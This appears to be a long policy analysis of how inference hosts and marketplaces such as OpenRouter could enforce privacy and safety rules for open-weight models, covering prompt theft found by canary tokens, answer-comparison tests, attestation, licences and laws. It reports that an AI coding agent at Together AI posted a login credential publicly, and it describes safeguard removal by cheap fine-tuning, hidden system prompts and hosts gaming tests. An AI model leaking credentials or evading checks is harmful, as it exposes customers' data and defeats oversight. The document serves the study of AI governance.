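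Each request to OpenRouter names a model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenRouter passes the request to a host that offers the model and meets the customer's conditions. It chooses among these hosts by current price, speed and reliability, and tries another if the first one fails, according to a Hugging Face announcement quoted in らぼまる's *Hugging Face、OpenRouterと連携 オープンウェイト運用強化* (2026). Customers can also name the host they want or exclude hosts they distrust.

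Hugging Face used to run its own router. On 16 November 2026 it began sending its language-model requests through OpenRouter, which uses more than 80 providers (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces*, 2026). OpenRouter (2026) said in August that it was handling more than 10 trillion tokens a day. Miller, in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026), gives a figure of roughly 25 trillion by November.

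Phala, a small host that specialises in keeping prompts private, depended heavily on this traffic. Miller reports that OpenRouter sent it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of its business, until 11 November and none after that. Those tokens were at most about 0.3% of OpenRouter's total, so OpenRouter could drop Phala with little loss of business.

Routing also affects displacement. If a marketplace treated a request blocked by one host's filter as a failure, it would automatically send the request to the next host, which might have no filter. But a marketplace can see one customer's requests to many hosts, which no single host can. If it kept enough records, it could notice someone taking a refused request from host to host and suspend the account.

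### Two million planted secrets

In November 2026 the security company Dragos showed that some hosts were not keeping their customers' prompts private. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, led the work and describes it in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). Between July and November, Dragos sent popular AI services about two million prompts containing "canary tokens", which are fake secrets that exist only to reveal who has read them. The tokens were unique web links and login details, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud. If someone opened a link or tried a key, Dragos could look up the prompt it came from.

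A used key is strong evidence that someone read the prompt. But a thief can copy a prompt without trying the key in it, so the number of leaks Dragos found is a minimum.

Attackers broke into three inference providers, the first in mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The largest theft involved about 200 Amazon keys, according to *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026). Dragos had planted each key in a single request to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The attacker took all of those requests, including some that the provider had rejected before the model ran, so the copying must have happened as requests arrived. The attacker tried some keys within hours. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, and Dragos believes the attackers almost certainly copied those too (Constantin,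 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

Some of the stolen requests carried a Zero Data Retention flag, meaning the host should not store the prompt or the answer after processing. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. Even if a host keeps its promise to store nothing, an attacker with access to its systems can copy prompts as they arrive.

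Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace, which Dragos did not name, individuals offered models at the lowest prices and logged customers' prompts. One of them, using a Mac on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. Another router was secretly forwarding some of its customers' traffic to this marketplace, but told Dragos that it has since stopped.

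Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab had fetched the links in more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. Sending the prompts to an American host did not always prevent this, because some hosts that resold the lab's models passed requests back to it. In a separate case, someone posted a link from a 24-day-old prompt in a chat on the Chinese workplace app Feishu. People in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

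### What OpenRouter did

Dragos published its findings on 19 November. Three days later, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn 125 endpoints (each one provider's entry point for one model) from its Zero Data Retention category. Some of these endpoints belonged to providers the researchers had flagged, and OpenRouter withdrew others as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). OpenRouter also notified customers who might have lost data, and said the tests had found no breach of its own systems.

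OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to test hosts continually. It is also checking whether hosts forward requests to third parties. Without this check, a host that OpenRouter removes could keep receiving requests through one that it still lists. Endpoints that lost their no-retention status must pass checks to regain it.

By 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. Miller, citing a post on X, says they were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. The three removed providers were not necessarily the three where Dragos found attackers. Withholding the names protects hosts from a mistaken accusation, but it leaves people who buy directly from the removed providers without a warning. OpenRouter links to the notices that some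 affected providers have published.

The case shows that a marketplace can punish hosts quickly and make them prove that they have improved. It gives less reason to expect that a marketplace will detect violations, since an outside company found the first theft, which had begun four months before OpenRouter's announcement. The programmer Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, calls the no-retention flag "sort of a wish, not a hard rule". The flag determined which hosts could receive a request, but OpenRouter could not see what happened to the request afterwards.

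### From privacy promises to safety rules

All the promises that OpenRouter acted on were about privacy. The published findings do not show whether any of these hosts had weakened a filter or answered dangerous requests. In a result more relevant to safety, Dragos found a seller that adds about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. That is enough for a long system prompt, which could make a model stricter or looser without the customer knowing.

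A marketplace would find it harder to enforce safety rules, partly because many hosts have not promised to follow any. Fireworks, for example, does not break a promise when a model it hosts answers a request that Microsoft's filter would have blocked. OpenRouter would first have to write a rule and require every host to accept it.

Customers also have different interests in promises about privacy and promises about safety. A law firm is harmed if its prompts leak, so it has good reason to complain and to choose a safer host. OpenRouter can therefore make privacy optional. By default, its data collection setting allows hosts that may store prompts, and customers who object can change it. An optional safety filter would not stop a fraudster, who would leave it off. To affect the people most likely to cause harm, a marketplace would have to apply the filter to everyone, including customers who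 do not want it.

Testing would be simpler than it was for Dragos, which had to wait for a thief to use a key. A tester who sends a dangerous request sees the answer immediately. If a host refuses 300 dangerous requests chosen at random, the tester can be about 95% confident that it would answer fewer than 1% of similar ones. Testing one model on 80 hosts this way would take 24,000 requests, just over 1% of the number Dragos sent. But 1% is far too high for the few harms that a single answer is enough to cause. Showing that each host answers fewer than one request in 10,000 would take about 30,000 requests per host, or 2.4 million in total.

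A host might also recognise the tests and behave better during them, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected an official emissions test. A marketplace is well placed to prevent this because it can mix test requests with its customers' real ones, and the host may be unable to tell them apart.

### Comparing a host's answers with the original model's

A host's answers can also show whether it is running the model it advertises. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin proposed a statistical test for this. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a reference copy of the published weights, many times each because sampling is random and a single answer from each would prove nothing. The test then checks whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model.

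It measures the gap between the two sets with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference copy, y and y′ are two from the host, k measures how similar two answers are, and E is the average. If the host runs the same model, its answers resemble the reference answers as much as they resemble one another, and the result is zero apart from chance variation.

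In a simplified example, k is 1 when two answers both refuse or both don't refuse, and 0 otherwise. The reference copy refuses a certain request 90% of the time, and the host's copy refuses it 60% of the time. Two reference answers then match 82% of the time, two host answers match 52% of the time, and one of each matches 58% of the time. The result is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. The real test compares the text of the answers, so it can also detect changes unrelated to refusals.

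With about ten samples per prompt, the test detected alterations such as compression and fine-tuning 77.4% of the time in the median case. Gao and her colleagues then ran it on commercial hosts of four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Answers from 11 of the 31 endpoints differed from those of Meta's published weights. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, only one or two of the 31 would be expected to differ by chance. Compression or a software fault could have caused the differences, so the result does not show that the hosts were dishonest. The test results are also more than two years old, and the hosts and models have changed since.

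The test would detect a filter only if the prompts triggered it, and even then it could not distinguish a filter from a system prompt or an altered model. It could also fail a careful host whose good filter makes its answers differ from those of the bare weights, while passing a host that adds nothing. A marketplace that required hosts to match the original model on dangerous requests would be asking them to remove their own safeguards. It could avoid this by comparing each host with a reference copy that has the promised filter attached.

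### Checks by the developer

In September 2025, Moonshot began publishing its comparisons of the copies of Kimi that other companies host, along with the software for repeating them. The checks focus on tool calling because customers who use Kimi as an agent soon notice when tool calls fail. The checks measure how often a host's copy calls a tool when Moonshot's own service does, and how often its calls follow the required format.

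Publishing results under each host's name gave hosts a commercial reason to fix faults. A developer also has the best reference copy of its model and knows how the model should behave. However, Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it gains customers when a rival host looks unreliable. Anyone can check Moonshot's figures by repeating the tests, but Moonshot still chooses what to test.

A host with no safety filter could still score perfectly on tool calls. Moonshot could add dangerous requests to the comparison, but this would show only whether a host follows Moonshot's standards, which may not suit every host's customers.

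### A signed record of the code

Hardware attestation checks the software on the host's machine instead of the model's answers. Processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia can run a model in a protected area that is supposed to be closed even to the machine's owner. The processor takes a fingerprint of the code running there and includes it in a signed certificate, called an attestation. The host publishes the source code so that anyone can calculate the expected fingerprint. The customer's software compares the two fingerprints and sends an encrypted prompt only if they match. The approved code then decrypts the prompt inside the protected area and passes it to the model.

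Attestation is the most promising way to verify a filter. If the filter is part of the approved code, the host cannot remove it without changing the code's fingerprint. Attestation can also cover the weights if the code checks their fingerprint before loading them.

But a valid attestation does not mean the code is safe. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) appears under a banner advertising "private, uncensored models" on the company's attested service. A customer can verify exactly what code runs there, but the model may still have had its refusals removed. To use attestation for safety, a marketplace would have to decide which filters to accept and then check for their fingerprints.

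Two incidents in November 2026 also exposed practical weaknesses. Phala runs only attested services, but Miller reports that its breached server was in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area. Someone had earlier reported similar problems with Phala's traffic.

NEAR AI had confidential computing turned on, but the approved code had a flaw. The company used SGLang, a popular program for running models, and had not set a password on one of SGLang's administrative functions. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a second flaw to reach such a function and run code on the server. The attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including confidential ones. NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing does not protect against flaws in the software running inside it.

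Publishing the code did not prevent this. An outside company, teemoon, had reviewed every version since July and noted the missing password in August, but missed the two steps the attacker used. Miller writes that this kind of software has had almost no professional audits, and that four volunteer reviews, including his own, overlooked a different flaw at another private service, Venice.

| Check | Weights | Filter | Usage rule |
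|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison of answers | Detects many alterations but not their cause | Only if the prompts include requests it should block | No |
| Developer's public tests | Detects faults in the abilities tested | Only if the developer adds such requests | No |
| Hardware attestation | Yes, if the certificate covers them | Yes, if the filter runs in the protected area | Only the parts written as code |

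Usage rules are the hardest to verify because they depend on what customers intend. No fingerprint can show whether a customer who asks for a polite letter written as if from a bank plans to send it to a thousand strangers. An attested program could block an account after ten flagged requests, and anyone could confirm that it has this rule. A tester could also pose as a fraudster to see whether the host closes the account. But on a marketplace the host may see only OpenRouter as its customer, so OpenRouter may have to enforce such rules itself.

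### Monitoring abuse without keeping prompts

MiniMax, a Chinese lab, responded to OpenRouter's findings on 24 November. It said its security monitoring system had extracted links from some requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of the requests had been marked for no retention. MiniMax has since deleted the links and switched off the mechanism on the routes where it has confirmed the problem. It says it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached anyone else.

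If that explanation is right, a safety measure led to a broken privacy promise. A host that looks for malicious links has to read them, and opening a link is one way to find out whether it is dangerous. But the link may lead to a customer's private document. A marketplace that requires both monitoring and no retention has to specify what a host may examine, whether it may open links, and what it may keep.

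Keeping prompts to detect abuse also creates a risk that they will be stolen. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* describes how an AI coding agent at the inference provider Together AI posted a login credential in a public repository. An outsider used it to download samples of customers' prompts from June and July, then tested secrets found in them. Prompts stored for safety reasons could be stolen in the same way.

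Attestation could reduce this conflict. A filter in the protected area can check each prompt without showing it to the host's staff. It could also count each account's blocked requests and delete their text. The host might then notice a customer who repeatedly asks for malware.

### Hosts that can do without the marketplace

A marketplace has little power over a host that finds its own customers. Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup, advertises AI that "doesn't say no". In August 2026 it launched a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards, as Wright reported in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (2026). Customers can go straight to the company's website. Removing such a host from a marketplace would make it harder to find but wouldn't shut it down, much as Gab kept running after other social media servers blocked it.

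Marketplaces have even less control over self-hosters, because they can't test their models or close their accounts. Privacy failures may lead more users to self-host. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list for self-hosting costs $6,950, which a law firm could easily afford after a leak. But Dragos thinks that for most teams, self-hosting makes sense only for their most sensitive work.

### The marketplace's own interests

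OpenRouter attracts customers with low prices and a wide choice, selling credits that work with any model or provider on its service. Removing hosts narrows that choice, and safety checks could add cost or delay. The November removals are limited evidence of how OpenRouter would handle this conflict, since Phala carried so little of its traffic. Removing a large host with the lowest price for a popular model would hurt its business much more. OpenRouter also had a commercial reason to act on leaked prompts, because customers who fear for their data may leave. It might not lose any customers over a host that answers too many dangerous requests.

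In August 2026 OpenRouter announced that it was selling itself to Stripe, the payment company that handles cards for Civitai's safe-for-work site. OpenRouter praised Stripe's skill at handling fraud and abuse, which could help OpenRouter identify criminal customers. Payment companies have also made hosts adopt stricter content rules than they wanted, and owning OpenRouter would give Stripe a more direct way to impose such rules. OpenRouter has promised that its commitment to treating models equally "doesn't bend to any model, any provider, or any parent company". A marketplace that keeps such a promise strictly may hesitate to favour hosts with better safeguards, even if it has the tests to identify them.

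## Do licences and laws bind every host?

A developer's licence seems to reach even the hosts that marketplaces cannot, because the same terms come with every copy of the model, but most popular open-weight models have licences that allow almost any use. Laws can also reach these hosts and punish violations with fines or prison, though each law covers only some hosts and some harms.

### What the licences of popular models allow

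A licence gives other people permission to use a developer's work on certain conditions. An acceptable use policy lists what they must not do with it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on both for the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Only 106 models (21.2%) referred to an acceptable use policy, while 307 (61.4%) had permissive licences. Most of these were Apache 2.0 or MIT licences, which let anyone use, change and pass on a model as long as they keep the copyright notice.

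The 21.2% figure understates how many developers have written a policy. Alibaba has one for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues did not count it because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models made up another 19.2% of the sample, so including them would raise the share to 40.4%. Someone who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face could easily miss the policy.

The policies also differ widely. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which released the weights of their main models, and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69 restrictions and the startup Writer's had 14. Disinformation appeared in 26 policies but weapons in only seven. These figures date from April 2024, but a host that offers models from several developers still faces differing policies. If it followed each one exactly,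 its rules for a customer would change whenever the customer switched to another developer's model.

### Why a use policy may not bind a host

If a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and posts a separate web page forbidding its use for surveillance, a surveillance company can answer that the licence permits that use. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without restricting their purpose, and it lists every condition for redistributing the work. Chae and colleagues conclude that this leaves no legal room for limits on use. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open source licences, also rejects any licence that excludes particular fields of work.

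A developer can avoid this conflict by writing the policy into a custom licence, as Meta does for Llama, but the licence may still be weak. Copyright licences permit something that copyright law would otherwise forbid, and no court has settled whether copyright protects model weights. Chae and colleagues think it probably does not, because copyright requires a human author. In that case, a host would not need the developer's permission to copy the weights, and the developer would have to rely on contract law.

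A contract normally requires both sides to agree. In 2014 a US appeals court refused to hold a customer of the bookseller Barnes & Noble to terms linked at the bottom of the company's web pages, because the customer lacked adequate notice of them. A host that gets its copy of a model from another uploader may never see the developer's terms. Requiring people to click "I agree" before they download gives much better evidence of consent, but mainly against the person who clicked.

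The developer also has to discover the breach. A phishing email does not show which model wrote it, and OpenAI receives no data from most copies of gpt-oss that other people run. Developers can find a website that openly breaks their rules, but they have almost no chance of finding a fraudster who runs the same model at home.

Private contracts are a stronger tool. Klyman notes that developers often sign separate agreements with cloud companies and other distributors, and that these commonly restrict use. Both sides know the terms, and the distributor may want technical help or early access to the next model, which would give it a reason to comply. A small host that only downloads the weights has no such agreement and may not want anything else from the developer.

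Chae and colleagues propose adapting Apache 2.0 for AI models and attaching a use policy to it, alongside a standard safety card. They accept that developers would struggle to detect breaches and sue over them, so they also propose other measures, such as asking people to acknowledge the safety information before they download a model and having hubs remove models that people repeatedly misuse. But most of these measures depend on the hub, and Hugging Face's record of removals is uneven.

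### When a host becomes a provider under EU law

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", which is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and first supplies it in the EU under their own name. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), a developer who uploads a model to a hub is the provider, and the hub is not. By the same logic, an inference provider that later serves the unchanged weights would not normally become the model's provider in this legal sense.

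The EU AI Act requires providers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

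A host that modifies a model can become the provider of the new version. The European Commission sets the test as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and offers a rule of thumb for recognising one. The modification should use more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, N, times the amount of training data, D. For a host that continues training the same model, N cancels out:

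(N × D_new) / (N × D_original) = D_new / D_original > 1/3

If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the host would need to train it on another 5 trillion to cross the one-third threshold. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens would use less than a millionth of the original computation. If a host cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10²³ for others.

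Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples, for under $0.20, compromised a model's safety training. Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot because the most dangerous modifications fall below the threshold.

The rules may still cover some modifications below the one-third figure, which is only an indication. The underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, so the European Commission could argue that someone who removes a very capable model's safeguards has become its provider, however little computation that took. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases, and describes those cases as the ones above one-third. A host would have good reason to rely on that. The EU's Court of Justice would make the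 final decision, because the guidelines do not bind the courts.

The Act also does not require a host to tell the original developer what it has changed. The law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that the developer of a systemic-risk model therefore lacks information it needs to meet its duty to keep assessing the model's risks. Orrick advises putting reporting duties and audit rights into the licence, but an MIT licence contains neither.

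A model can still qualify as open source in the EU if its licence limits some uses. The European Commission accepts narrow, proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety or fundamental rights, but it rejects licences that forbid commercial use or charge hosts once they exceed a certain number of users. The EU's definition allows more restrictions on use than the Open Source Initiative's, but few developers seem to have taken advantage of this.

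### What changed in the EU in 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It expects to rely mainly on discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those fail (CADE, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*). The Commission's model evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so the AI Office is likely to concentrate on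 large developers rather than the thousands of people who modify their models.

Other parts of the Act apply to finished AI systems, such as chatbots, so they reach more hosts. Since August, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, and providers of generators have had to put machine-readable marks in the output. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Organisations that use these systems in their work, which the Act calls "deployers", must label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Companies outside the EU have the same duties if they offer their systems there.

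A July 2026 amendment added a ban that comes much closer to a safety rule for hosts. Since 2 December, it has prohibited AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets different tests for suppliers and deployers. A supplier breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical changes and the supplier has no reasonable safeguards to prevent this. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material.

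The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives filters, refusal training and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. The image-editing apps on Hugging Face that undressed a woman on request look like clear targets for enforcement, but the supplier would probably be whoever published each app, and some publishers may be hobbyists regulators cannot easily find.

Developers of open models get some allowance. The preamble says that the corrections a supplier must make after misuse should be reasonable for how the system was released, and it mentions open-source releases. The original developer also has a good defence if someone makes a significant technical change to remove the safeguards. Anyone who supplies the altered version may be breaking the ban.

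The same amendment delayed other duties. Companies that use AI for "high-risk" decisions, such as hiring or credit, will have to assign people to oversee it and follow the supplier's instructions. For most such systems, the start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Cooley (2026). National authorities will do much of the enforcement, and many have been slow to prepare. 高 reports that by March only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of a contact point for enforcement.

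### California's rules on marking AI content

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to developers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users. They must offer users a visible label and put a hidden one in the content. If they license the system, their contracts must require licensees to preserve its ability to add these labels.

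Under California's AI Transparency Act, a developer that learns a licensee has removed a system's ability to include the required disclosure in its output must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system (text in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment*). According to TechInformed, developers face a penalty of $5,000 per violation, each day counts as a separate violation, and government lawyers can ask a court to stop a licensee who keeps using the system.

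This rule fits badly with permissive licences. Apache 2.0 grants copyright permission irrevocably, so a developer that releases an image model under it has no obvious way to withdraw permission from one host. The licence also doesn't require anyone to keep the hidden labels. Large developers of open image models may therefore need a custom licence to comply, but a custom licence would not help them notice a self-hoster who switches the labels off.

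An amendment known as AB 853 imposes duties on "GenAI hosting platforms" from 1 January 2027. LexBlog explains that the term covers websites and apps that let Californians download a system's source code or weights. This means model hubs, but not companies that only run a model for their customers. Mayer Brown (2025) adds that a hub is covered whether or not it charges for the download.

A hub must not knowingly offer a generator that fails to place the required labels. A hub as large as Hugging Face could argue that it had not knowingly offered a model whose file it had never examined, though a detailed complaint would make that argument harder to sustain. Even if a hub removed every offending model, people could still download a compliant one and switch off its labels. The rules also exclude models that only write text, so they would not address phishing emails or instructions for making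 weapons.

### Laws that target publication, tools and public services

The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms that carry their users' content to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It therefore covers a site like Civitai that displays what its users make. The law does not forbid making such an image or offering a model that can make one, so it applies differently to an inference provider that returns a picture privately to one customer.

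The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted to create child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Because the offence includes possession, it applies to self-hosters who never publish anything, whereas the EU's ban does not apply to purely personal use. The UK offence does not cover a general image model merely because somebody could misuse it. Police first have to find the tool, and prosecutors then have to show that it was made or adapted for this purpose.

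China puts the most direct duty on hosts. Its Interim Measures of July 2023 require companies that offer generative AI to the public to act against illegal use by warning customers, limiting functions or suspending the service. Klyman contrasts this with the AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their use policies but not to enforce them. Chinese guidance from 2024 lists 31 risks that services must guard against. They include subverting state power and spreading false information, so the same rules that could stop fraud also enforce political censorship. The measures apply to services for the public in China, so a host in another country can run weights published by DeepSeek or Moonshot without any of these duties.

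### A small host with customers abroad

A three-person company in Singapore might fine-tune DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on a few million tokens and sell it as a customer-service chatbot. Online shops in Germany might then use the chatbot on their websites.

The Singapore company has almost no obligations to DeepSeek. The MIT licence requires anyone who passes on copies to include the copyright notice, but the company keeps the weights on its own machines. It does not have to report its changes or preserve the model's refusals. Its fine-tuning is far below the one-third threshold, so DeepSeek remains the provider of the underlying model and the company does not have to document that model.

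However, the company is probably the provider of the chatbot, because it sells the finished system under its own name. It must make sure the shops' customers know they are talking to an AI, and must mark the generated text in a way that software can detect. The German shops are deployers, so they must take some steps to help their staff understand AI, although the 2026 amendment makes clear that they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

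Small changes to the business would create new duties.

| Change | New duty |
|---|---|
| The company adds an image editor for EU customers | It needs reasonable safeguards against child abuse images and sexual images of real people without their consent |
| A German shop publishes a deepfake made with the editor | The shop must label it |
| The company shows American users' pictures in a public gallery | It must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request |
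| It opens the chatbot to the public in China | It must act against illegal use by its customers |
| It retrains the model with half the original computation | It becomes the provider of the modified model in the EU |

California's rules would not affect the company while it sells only text. If it added an image editor built on a model licensed from a large developer, it might have to keep hidden labels working, even though it would still have far fewer than a million users.

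Suppose the fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals, and a customer uses the model to write scam emails to pensioners in Spain. The customer has committed fraud, but none of the rules above required the company to test whether its model would help with fraud, tell anyone that the refusals had weakened, or keep records that could identify the customer. DeepSeek has no duty to the pensioners either. If the fraudster had run the model at home, there would be no company to question.

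The pensioners might try to sue the host for negligence, but they would have to show that its model wrote the emails and that the host should have foreseen the fraud. If they won, they might have to collect the money in Singapore. Gomes suggests that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive could make companies that deploy modified models pay for some harms. The directive covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and lets people claim compensation for injury and for damage to property or data, but not normally for money lost to a scam.

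European regulators would also have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no office or assets in the EU. A payment processor or marketplace might have more influence over such a company than the law does.

### Should the law regulate release, hosting or use?

A rule on release applies before anyone can copy the weights. Relatively few developers can train the most capable models, so a regulator would have far fewer companies to watch than if it regulated hosts. But a rule on release affects every later use, including a hospital's, and it binds only developers who fear the regulator or want access to its market. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market, the European Commission treats whoever builds the model into a product for the EU as the model's provider. This closes a loophole, but the provider's duties may then fall on a small company that did not train the model and knows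 little about its training data.

Hosts can see requests and change their rules within a day, which developers of open models cannot do. A law on hosting can also require different safeguards for a homework service and a psychiatric clinic. But such a law works mainly on companies, and it gives them a reason to read their customers' prompts. Some of the people these companies refuse will run a smaller model at home.

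Laws against harmful use do not restrict honest users, and they also apply to people who host models themselves. But authorities usually enforce them after the harm, and can do so only if someone identifies the offender. That may be acceptable for ordinary fraud, for which police already rely on such laws, but it is a poor defence against someone who wants instructions for starting an epidemic. For that harm, only limits on what developers release would take effect early enough on every host, and they would not work on weights that are already public.

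The United States is debating whether to ban Chinese open-weight models. The Department of Homeland Security's October order on DeepSeek covers only federal civilian procurement, but a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban imports of AI technology from China. People who favour restrictions worry about hidden flaws in the models, Chinese state influence and American dependence on a rival's technology. Opponents answer that the files are already on computers all over the world, and that a ban would hurt American companies while foreign hosts kept running the models. A ban would also take Chinese models away from organisations defending themselves against cyberattacks, such as Hugging Face, which used one to investigate the attack on its systems.

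A US ban on Chinese models would probably affect the largest models most, because few people can run them at home. American hosts and marketplaces would have to drop some of their most popular models. Customers could still buy access from a host abroad, but a bank or hospital is unlikely to do so in secret. The ban would be very hard to enforce for small models. Someone could also get around it by fine-tuning a Chinese model and renaming it.

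Gomes argues that restrictions can make matters worse by moving use to places where nobody can see it. The evidence comes from related problems. One smuggling network moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations had evidence or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. Both examples show that people get round restrictions, but not how many others obeyed or whether total use fell. Civitai's ban is a closer comparison, and most of the models it covered may never have reappeared on Hugging Face.

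The claim also assumes that somebody could see the use before the restriction. This is true of a host that monitors its customers, much less true of one that keeps no logs, and not true of a self-hoster. Gomes would pair any restriction with an alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services, and expects this to keep more users where someone can supervise them. Students and volunteers who need a capable model for honest work might well accept that offer. Gomes concedes that people who want to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere.

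## What standards could independent hosts share?

Laws and licences leave many hosts free to run a model without testing it or telling anyone how they have changed it. Hosts could still agree on their own standards, but few exist. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no commonly adopted standard even for deciding when to release an advanced model's weights. One company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

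Proposed standards for hosts range from filling in a form to removing dangerous material from training data. Their value depends largely on whether a small host can afford them, whether anyone can check compliance, and what a host loses by refusing.

### A card that lists what each host has changed

Nearly every popular model has a model card, but the cards often omit what a host needs to know about safety. Of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues surveyed, 498 had a card and 376 had fields specific to safety. Many safety sections gave only general warnings, such as that the model might produce harmful content. The most downloaded models were no better documented than the others.

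Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card. The developer names the models that influenced the new one, including any whose outputs served as training data, because a model trained on another's outputs can pick up its refusal behavior. The developer also describes the safety training and can report how the model responds to direct harmful requests, role-play and conversations that escalate gradually. Another section lists what nobody has tested. Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model must update or replace the card, and should at least repeat a few important safety tests.

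This card describes a model but not how a host runs it. Hosts could add a page listing the exact version of the weights, any compression or fine-tuning, the filters and their thresholds, and how long they keep logs. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Microsoft would list its default filters, and Fireworks would state that it had added none.

A small host that runs unmodified weights could probably complete the page in an hour. One that fine-tunes its model would also need test prompts and someone to judge the answers. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers tend to describe their own models favourably, and suggest outside audits and checks by hubs. A marketplace could check a host's page by comparing the host's answers with the original model's, or by using attestation to confirm that a filter is running.

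A hub could delist a model that has no model card, and a marketplace could stop sending customers to a host that leaves its safety page blank. People who run models on their own hardware would lose nothing by ignoring both requirements. Fraudsters could also use the safety pages, like a public blocklist, to find permissive hosts, so hosts might show the section on filters only to marketplaces and business customers.

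### One filter with many local policies

Disclosure shows how hosts differ but does not improve their filters. Hosts could all use OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models to filter content, with each host writing its own policy.

OpenAI tested the models with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that runs a community where safety teams share test results and advice. ROOST's *Open collaboration in action inside the open safeguard hackathon* describes a hackathon the community held. OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed ROOST in February 2025 with $27 million, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. That is more than 20 times the annual budget that IFTAS planned but could not raise for its work with social media servers.

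The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, with 20 billion parameters, does fairly well on clearly harmful requests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 24 filtering systems on 1,100 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. The gpt-oss-safeguard model caught 89.0% of the harmful requests and raised no false alarms. Qwen3Guard, an 8-billion-parameter filter trained on fixed categories of harm, caught 94.9%, also with no false alarms. But the test excluded borderline requests, so a clinic or a crime novelist should expect more wrongful refusals than in this test.

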